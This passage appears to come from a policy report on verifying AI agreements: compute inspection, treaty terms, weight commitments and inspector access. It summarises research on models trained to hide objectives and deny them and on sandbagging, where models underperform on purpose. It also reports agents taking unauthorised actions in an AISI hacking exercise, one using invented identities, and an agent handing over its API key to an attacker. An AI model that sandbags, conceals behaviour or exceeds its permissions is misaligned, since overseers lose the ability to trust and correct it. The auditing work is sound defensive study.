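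Inspectors could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway device that would do this without giving the inspectors anyone's data. The device relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. In practice, nobody can produce a different file with the same hash.

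1. All traffic into and out of the data centre passes through the gateway. It removes places where the host could hide messages, such as the exact timing of data packets.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the inspectors. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent, so it can check that no secrets are leaving.
3. The host stores the original traffic.
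4. Later, inspectors pick some hashes, and the host must send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks whether the declared work would have produced that data.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every record. If the host has misreported one record in a thousand, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much traffic the records cover.

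Cankaya and colleagues present a design but no experimental results yet. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device should make it very hard for a host to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, though it wouldn't prevent the training itself. Someone could still carry the model out on a portable drive, so the design also relies on inspectors monitoring the building. Taps on the connections between chips would let inspectors observe training more directly, but Baker and colleagues warn that covering all those connections would mean redesigning hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chips.

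### Finding undeclared sites

None of these methods works at a site the inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as dangerous training needs fewer chips, detecting hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

Epoch AI, a research group, located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large facilities, so a government search would surely find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

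Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 20,000-chip site in the example would be visible. If the host split it into four buildings with 5,000 chips each, each building could use less than 10 megawatts and still reach 10^25 operations in 58 days.

Inspectors would then depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and suppliers. Hiding a data centre can create witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be hard to spot by satellite but which only a few companies know how to build. A tip from one of those companies is useful only if inspectors can visit the site.

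### Terms that have to bind the host

Four subjects are too important to leave to the host's consent. The wording in this table is invented.

| Subject | Wording that leaves the choice to the host | Wording that binds it |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | "Inspectors may propose additional sites." | "Inspectors may enter any building within 24 hours if they have credible evidence that it holds more than 1,000 AI chips." |
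| Logs | "The host will provide available records." | "From the day this agreement starts, the host will keep the listed logs for three years and send inspectors their hashes every hour." |
| Instruments | "The parties will agree on suitable equipment." | "Inspectors own the listed sensors and may install them on any chip. The host may examine identical ones." |
| Refusal | "The parties will consult." | "If access, data or a sensor reading is missing for 48 hours, the host will switch off the chips concerned until inspectors can account for their use." |

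The duty to keep logs has to begin long before any inspection, because no realistic notice period is short enough to stop a host from deleting digital records. Requiring the host to send inspectors hashes of its logs regularly solves much of this problem. If the host later deletes or edits a log, the inspectors will have a hash that doesn't match any remaining log. They can't recover the original log from the hash, so the agreement should say that they will treat the hours it covered as unexplained compute.

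Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and fraud detection. They record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips take. Keeping those records for three years should be cheap. Checkpoints and customers' messages take up more space and are far more sensitive, so negotiators might require the host to keep only a random sample, chosen by the inspectors. Inspectors also need their own sensors, because hashes can't show that a log was true when the host wrote it.

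Ownership of the sensors matters because the owner controls how they work. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator was assumed to have no physical access to the sensor. A real host will worry that a foreign sensor is spying on it. Baker and colleagues suggest simple designs that both sides examine, with the host free to take apart a random sample. Under the IAEA's template, installing equipment depends on the confidential subsidiary arrangements. An AI agreement would do better to put the right to install sensors in its main text, so that a host can't negotiate it away building by building.

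### The inspection articles of a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The 20,000 chips in the example would reach the approval threshold in 21 minutes and the ban threshold in 35 hours.

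The draft is strict about declared sites:

- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.
- Each country registers these chips within 120 days and updates the register at least every 90 days. Broken chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.
- A country gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body must approve the move.
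- American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any training run above 10^22 operations in writing before it starts.
- Countries accept continuous checks on how they use their chips. The methods may include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-running declared work.
- If the technical body can't be sure what chips are doing, the host must switch them off.

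The last term penalizes refusal without requiring anyone to prove a violation. However, each member of the treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could block an order to switch off its own chips. The approval rule for training is safer because a run can't lawfully begin until both countries' inspectors have signed.

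Undeclared sites are the draft's weak point, because the Executive Council must agree unanimously to each challenge inspection, so the United States and China can each veto an inspection of themselves. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the accused state has no vote under that treaty. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host country must give access within 24 hours, compared with the five days possible under the chemical convention. In the meantime, foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, and these searches go further than the convention's. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, although lists drawn up in advance could limit the delay. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

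This is a strong inspection right for every other country, but between the two countries that matter most, it depends more on the host's consent. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids either to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of verification.

The articles on chips, training and inspections contain no general duty to preserve operating logs. At declared sites, continuous monitoring would partly make up for the missing duty, because the technical body would have its own readings. At a hidden site, 24 hours is too short for 20,000 chips to complete a banned training run from scratch, but long enough to delete the records of an earlier one.

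Under the draft, a country with credible evidence of a banned project may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, normally after trying measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. The draft does not provide for a neutral finding, which neither superpower could veto, that one of them had refused an inspection. Without such a finding, the other superpower would have to either ignore its suspicions or act on evidence that nobody else had checked.

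### Trade secrets

Companies will object that inspectors could steal what makes their models valuable. The risk depends on the inspection method. Counting chips and measuring current reveal fairly little about how a model works, and the traffic gateway sends out only hashes. Re-running the training requires the code, data and checkpoints, which together are the company's main secrets.

Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-running in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that the two sides guard jointly. The inspectors supply the chips and make sure nobody tampers with them. The host controls everything that leaves the room, so a large amount of secret data can go in while only a short result, such as a pass or a fail, comes out. This is a form of managed access, and as in earlier inspections, both sides have to be convinced that the equipment does only what it is supposed to do.

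Security features inside ordinary AI chips could do a similar job more cheaply. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand attack by a government. Intel reported that in 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities across its own version of this technology and that of its competitor AMD.

The draft treaty handles secrets less carefully. It forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site, but American and Chinese inspectors must both check the training code, and the technical body must pass all the information it receives to both governments. American and Chinese companies could each reasonably fear that their methods would end up with a competitor in the other country. A pass-or-fail result from a trusted cluster would suit both better.

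The register of chips is also sensitive because a rival could use it to choose bombing targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same danger. That precedent is less reassuring for a country that can't retaliate. Iran, for example, has been reluctant to say where its uranium is.

### Inspecting private companies

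Private companies own most of the data centres that inspectors would need to enter, and few laws give anyone a right to inspect the compute inside. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The United States briefly required companies to report large training runs, but revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's power to evaluate models is a partial exception, although it focuses on the model rather than the chips.

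This is a good reason not to rely on today's law, but governments can change it. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents for inspectors who work permanently inside private businesses. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. The slaughterhouse rule is a particularly useful model because a company that keeps the inspector out has to stop work, without anyone needing to go to court first.

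Those inspectors work for the company's own government. Admitting foreign inspectors is a bigger step, though the United States took it when it passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law has a national security exception, and a similar one for AI could cover nearly every advanced data centre.

A law would also have to give the building's owner and the cloud company duties of their own, because AI developers often rent their chips. One of those duties should be to keep logs after the customer has left. Until such laws exist, an AI company can promise access by contract, but it should get the same promise from its suppliers before it signs.

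### When compute says less about capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. If better methods matter more than larger training runs, inspectors could measure a company's compute perfectly and still badly misjudge what its models can do.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about 6,700 next year and 2,200 the year after, if the training run stayed the same length. Within a year, the site needed to train it would go from easy for satellites to detect to too small for them to detect reliably. Compute requirements may now be falling faster, since METR found that Anthropic's models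 were improving about twice as fast as before.

Lowering the compute limit each year would keep pace for a while, but inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites. The draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and would check this through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Such inspections are much more intrusive, and a few researchers with ordinary computers are harder to find than a data centre. Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim for verification, which is to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build such models. They doubt that any agreement could prevent a given capability forever.

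Kaplan's point is therefore a strong objection to using compute as the only measure of danger, but a weaker objection to inspecting compute. The records that inspectors need for re-running include the training code, so they could also reveal that a company had found a much more efficient method. Inspectors would still have to test the finished model to learn what it can do, and they would need to know that the weights they were testing were the ones the company used.

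## Inspection terms for verifying model weights

Inspectors who examine a model's weights need to establish whether it is the model the company declared and what it can do. These require separate checks, because inspectors could confirm that they have the right file without knowing whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent, or test a model for a month before discovering that the company's customers were using a different one.

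### Committing a company to one set of weights

Hashes, the short codes that a gateway could compute from a data centre's traffic, can settle much of the first question. SHA-256, a standard method, turns a file of any size into a code of 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. An agreement could use it like this:

1. The company computes the hash of its finished weights and sends the code to the inspectors.
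2. Some months later, it loads the weights for an inspection.
3. The inspectors watch the computer calculate the hash again, using software that both sides have checked.
4. They compare the two codes.

If the codes match, the inspectors have the file that the company committed to at the start. If someone had changed even one of its trillion numbers, the second code would be completely different. Two terabytes is a lot to hash in one pass, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a shortcut for large blocks of numbers, in which AI chips hash many small chunks at the same time and an ordinary processor then hashes the list of results. The final code still depends on every chunk and the order of the chunks.

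If a company declares a model by its plain hash, anyone who already has a copy of the weights can hash it and confirm that it is the declared model. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this by mixing a secret random number into the calculation. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment must be hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the model, and binding, so that the company can't later find a different model to fit the same code.

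The company has to commit to a hash of the model's weights before it sees the tests. Luck and colleagues showed that a company with advance knowledge of an audit's questions could produce a model that was over 99% accurate on them but under 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. If the company committed only after seeing the questions, it could commit to a model rigged this way, and the hash would still match when inspectors tested it.

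### Is the committed model the one in use?

Inspectors can't use a matching hash to detect models the company never declared. To find those, they need the chip counts, power readings and records they would use to verify training compute, or an employee who tells them about an undeclared model.

Even an honest company rarely runs only one version of a model's weights. It may compress them to make them cheaper to run, or train them slightly further for a particular customer. Each version has its own hash, so inspectors need the hash of every version, and a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Identical weights can also behave differently under different standing instructions or safety filters, which are not part of the weights file.

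The company could also show inspectors the committed model and give its customers another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might save money by replacing a large model with a smaller or compressed one. This is hard to detect from the answers alone, because the provider can recognise test questions and send them to the right model. Comparing answers statistically helps, but *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applies this method to open-weight models, where the tester can run a genuine copy. Inspectors of a secret model don't have a copy unless the company provides one.

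Researchers have proposed stronger checks:

- Inspectors can re-run a random sample of past requests on the committed weights, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and see whether the answers agree with the company's records. If the company used an undeclared model for 1% of the recorded requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.
- The company can run the model in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents from the machine's owner and signs a statement of what it ran. In the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signed record ties one output to the hash of the weights, the input and the standing instructions.
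- The company can commit to the weights and to every intermediate value in a calculation. Inspectors then pick a random path from the output back to the input and check the arithmetic at each step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) sets out this method, which assumes that the commitment to the weights is itself correct.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed using enclaves to compare the hash at training, testing and deployment. It estimated that this method was one to four years from ready and said it was unclear whether the security features of existing AI chips were good enough. Re-running a sample needs no new hardware, so it is probably the best check to start with. But all these checks cover only the requests the company recorded or sent through the enclave. The company's researchers could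 be using a different model on unmonitored chips.

### The ladder from black-box to white-box access

After identifying a model, inspectors need to find out what it can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access to a model.

| Access | What inspectors can do | What it adds | What the company risks |
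|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with safety filters off | Finds dangerous abilities that appear in the answers | Relatively little |
| Grey-box | Train the model further on their own examples, and see the probability of each possible next word and some internal values | Draws out abilities that safety training has suppressed | Clues to the model's size and design |
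| White-box | Read and change all the internal values, and train the model towards any goal they choose | Can expose behaviour that questions miss | Reverse engineering, in the worst case of the weights themselves |

A company can give inspectors white-box access without giving them a copy of the weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let inspectors work on them through an interface.

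Inspectors also learn from material outside the model. A breakdown of the training data suggests which dangerous subjects the model may have learned, so inspectors know where to look. The company's own test reports let them check whether a poor score reflects a weak model or too little effort in testing. Staff can explain which versions exist and which records are worth requesting. According to The Decoder, METR's July 2026 list of what investigators need after an incident included staff interviews, complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved.

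How much inspectors can verify also depends on how long they have access. The EU's Code of Practice says that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough time to run existing tests, but not to design new ones for an unfamiliar model.

### What deeper access buys

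Companies resist deep access, so it matters how much inspectors gain from it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures this gain on three tasks, using small neural networks as stand-ins for auditors. It varies each stand-in's depth of access to a model, its number of examples of the model's behaviour, and its size (the paper's measure of computing power). In the two detection tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

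| Task | Models examined | Gain from deeper access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | None if the auditor saw only the final answer |
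| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first internal layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less | 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it |

Deeper access did little for the fairness task because that task measures the difference between two averages of the model's answers, and an auditor can improve the estimate by asking more questions. Deeper access helps more with detecting manipulation because a developer can easily report a plausible yes or no from another source, while the model's internal values carry traces of the query that produced them.

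Access to one of a model's internal layers helped auditors detect lies more than thousands of extra transcripts did. An auditor with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With the full set of transcripts and one layer, the score rose to 0.98. But these auditors had learned from labelled examples of one kind of lie. On other kinds, even the best-equipped auditors averaged 0.67, and on one kind, deeper access made them slightly worse. Real inspectors usually face the same difficulty because they have no labelled examples of what the company or the model is hiding.

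Goyal and colleagues varied access to internal layers but not to training data, and the classifiers in their first two tasks were tiny. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes an exercise closer to a real inspection. The organisers gave a language model a hidden objective and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with both the weights and the training data succeeded, but the team that could only send the model requests through an API did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and there were too few teams to estimate how often an API-only team would fail.

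A larger test gave a less favourable result for white-box access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour with different tools:

- With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.
- With the best black-box tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, it succeeded 58% of the time.
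- White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but hardly helped on some others. One, meant to push the target towards honesty, cut success across all the models to 22.3%.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a fairly small model and often failed to use what the tools found, so a better investigator might get more from the same access. The best black-box tool feeds the model raw text without the usual conversation format, which a customer's chat window doesn't allow. An agreement that promises only "black-box access" might not include this.

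The right to train the model further may be the most useful one for an inspector. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect *sandbagging*, where a model hides its capabilities during tests. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had 160 hours to identify them by questioning the models and examining their internal values, but classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

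That is still worse than guessing, but the extra training restored full performance in every sandbagging model with just one correct example of the task. It also improved some honest models, so the team couldn't use it to tell the two apart. Inspectors who want to know how dangerous a model could be don't necessarily need to detect sandbagging, so this result is more useful than the team's score suggests. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own may be harder to restore to full performance, and only one team in the contest tried to detect sandbagging.

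In all these hidden-behaviour exercises, researchers planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviour will also find behaviour that arises naturally. The evidence is too mixed to justify demanding white-box access for every question. It supports letting inspectors choose the depth of access once they know what they are looking for, because a company that sets the depth in advance will tend to set it too low for the hardest questions.

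### Why a model is easier to lose than a centrifuge

Someone who copies a file of model weights has the finished product, whereas an inspector who memorises the design of a centrifuge still needs a factory to build one. Sending two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, and the company may not notice. If the thief later promises to delete the copy, nobody can check that there isn't another.

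ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes that whoever steals a model can also run it without its developer's restrictions, and without paying the billions of dollars that training can cost. The article cites a Financial Times report that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale. Companies at that level can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by capable states. The Financial Times report contained no evidence that anyone had stolen either company's weights, according to Ynet (2026). Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work.

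The ratings support both sides of the argument over access. A company with weak defences has good reason not to add more people who could lose its weights, but it can hardly claim that keeping inspectors out makes the weights safe. RAND (2024), which published the scale, advised companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to authorise fewer people to use them. Giving inspectors their own copy would go against that advice, but few of the methods above require inspectors to have one.

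### Ways to examine weights without handing them over

Companies can manage access to weights in several ways, each of which puts something out of the inspectors' reach.

| Method | What inspectors can't easily check | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the company's offices | Whether its computers are running the model they appear to run | In use |
| Interface to internal values, with the weights on the company's servers | Anything the interface doesn't offer | Feasible, but outside evaluators often get only black-box access |
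| Limits on queries, time or output | Rare behaviour | In use |
| Secure enclave | Anything outside the approved program | Commercial services exist, but audits are at the trial stage |
| Cryptographic proofs | Anything that nobody has turned into an exact calculation | Mostly research |

The simplest option is for inspectors to work at the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues list precautions used in other industries, such as escorts, document rooms and temporary accounts. The weakness of working on site is that the company owns the machines, so inspectors need a trustworthy way to compute the hash before they rely on what the machines show.

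Query limits are harder to judge because they look harmless. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests, inspectors with 1,000 queries have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. With 30,000, they have a 95% chance. A limit on how fast data can leave the room hinders inspectors much less. At 10 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for reading answers, someone would need more than six years to smuggle out two terabytes of weights. This limit doesn't protect secrets short enough to fit on a page.

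Enclaves are the most promising option because they can protect both sides. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied biology questions, and the non-profit OpenMined built the system. The institute never saw the weights, and Anthropic never saw the questions. The enclave produced certificates that it had run only the code both sides had approved. After setup, the test took under two hours.

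The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and both it and the questions were already public, so no real secret was at stake. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ran safety tests on a newer open-weight model, Llama-3.1. Microsoft sells a service that runs language models in enclaves, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites such systems as a sign that the technology is becoming practical. Customers of that service mostly want protection from curious cloud staff. Inspectors face a harder problem because they need an enclave that withstands an owner with physical control of the chips and a strong motive to cheat.

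Protecting the inspectors' questions matters as much as protecting the weights, because a company that has seen the questions can train its next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that current practice doesn't protect the privacy of companies or evaluators well enough, and that evaluators' privacy has been particularly neglected.

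The OpenMined trial also let each party approve or deny every computation, which an access agreement shouldn't copy. This builds trust between willing partners, but in an inspection it gives the company a veto over each question. Beers and Toner acknowledge that some owners will decline studies they dislike, and suggest legislation to make them comply with important ones. An access agreement could similarly let the company object only if a computation would reveal its weights or another secret named in the agreement.

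### Inspectors as a leak risk

Companies have good reason to fear careless inspectors. METR, an evaluator, takes precautions against carelessness, though mistakes still happen. Its rules, as it described them in February 2026, sort information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model only by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues who know which company made it. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

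The following month, an attacker got in anyway, as METR (2026) later disclosed. A researcher with no access to sensitive material had put an AI-written application on a personal server, and a fault in it disabled the login without warning. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server for its API key, the password that lets a program use a company's models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and the developer had given it the credits free, so there was no bill.

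In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models probed METR's systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but it contained some output from restricted models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they got through. METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public websites onto separate systems.

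METR's list of the company data it handles includes model outputs, keys and confidential documents, but not weights. There is good reason to keep inspectors from handling weights, because when METR lost a key it could cancel it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy of the weights.

Companies' own contractors pose a similar risk. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group could use the model but apparently didn't obtain its weights.

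Inspectors can also cause harm without leaking anything. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Once, an agent used invented identities to try to influence real software developers. ComplexDiscovery, which covered the report, also found that one outside firm, Irregular, had run the test environments in three other incidents. A company that lets inspectors switch off a model's safeguards can fairly insist on a say in how they contain the tests.

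### Minimum terms for examining a model

An agreement on model weights needs at least four terms that hold when the company would rather refuse. The wording here is invented.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| The actual model and its variants | "Before anyone uses a model or variant above the agreed size, the company will send inspectors a commitment to its weights. Inspectors may test any of them." |
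| Choice of tests | "Inspectors choose the tests and the depth of access. The company may object only to protect a listed secret, within one working day, and must offer another way to answer the same question." |
| Retention after an incident | "The company will keep the weights of every model involved for two years, with the software needed to run them, and will let inspectors run them in isolation." |
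| What the company withheld | "Inspectors may publish, without approval, a list of what they requested and did not receive, and its effect on their conclusions." |

Variants matter because the version a company sells is rarely the most dangerous one it has. Testing a version without safety training will reveal more about what a thief could do with the weights. The commitments also define when each finding expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and an inspector's report that names one hash doesn't cover a model with a different hash. Companies produce huge numbers of minor variants, so the agreement needs a size or usage threshold for including them, and the company will probably argue for a high one.

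Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should set their own measures and criteria for tests instead of confirming ones the company has selected. The duty to offer an alternative when refusing access comes from managed access in chemical inspections. Under this duty, a company may refuse to release internal values, for example, if it runs the inspectors' program on those values and hands over the result.

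The retention term is a response to the Hugging Face attack, after which the investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Storing two terabytes for two years costs very little, but running the model again is dangerous. To reduce the risk, the two sides could split the decryption key so that neither could start the model alone, and run it only on computers with no outside connection.

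The last term, a statement of what the company withheld, is the easiest to write but may also be the easiest to lose. METR's staff guidance treats confirming that METR *doesn't* have access to something as a slip, because people can work out secrets by elimination. That is sound advice for conversation, but under a general confidentiality clause it would also stop inspectors from saying what a company had withheld. The agreement should therefore expressly exempt the statement from that clause. It can limit the description to broad categories, such as "training data" or "one unreleased model", which would warn readers about the gap without telling a competitor much.
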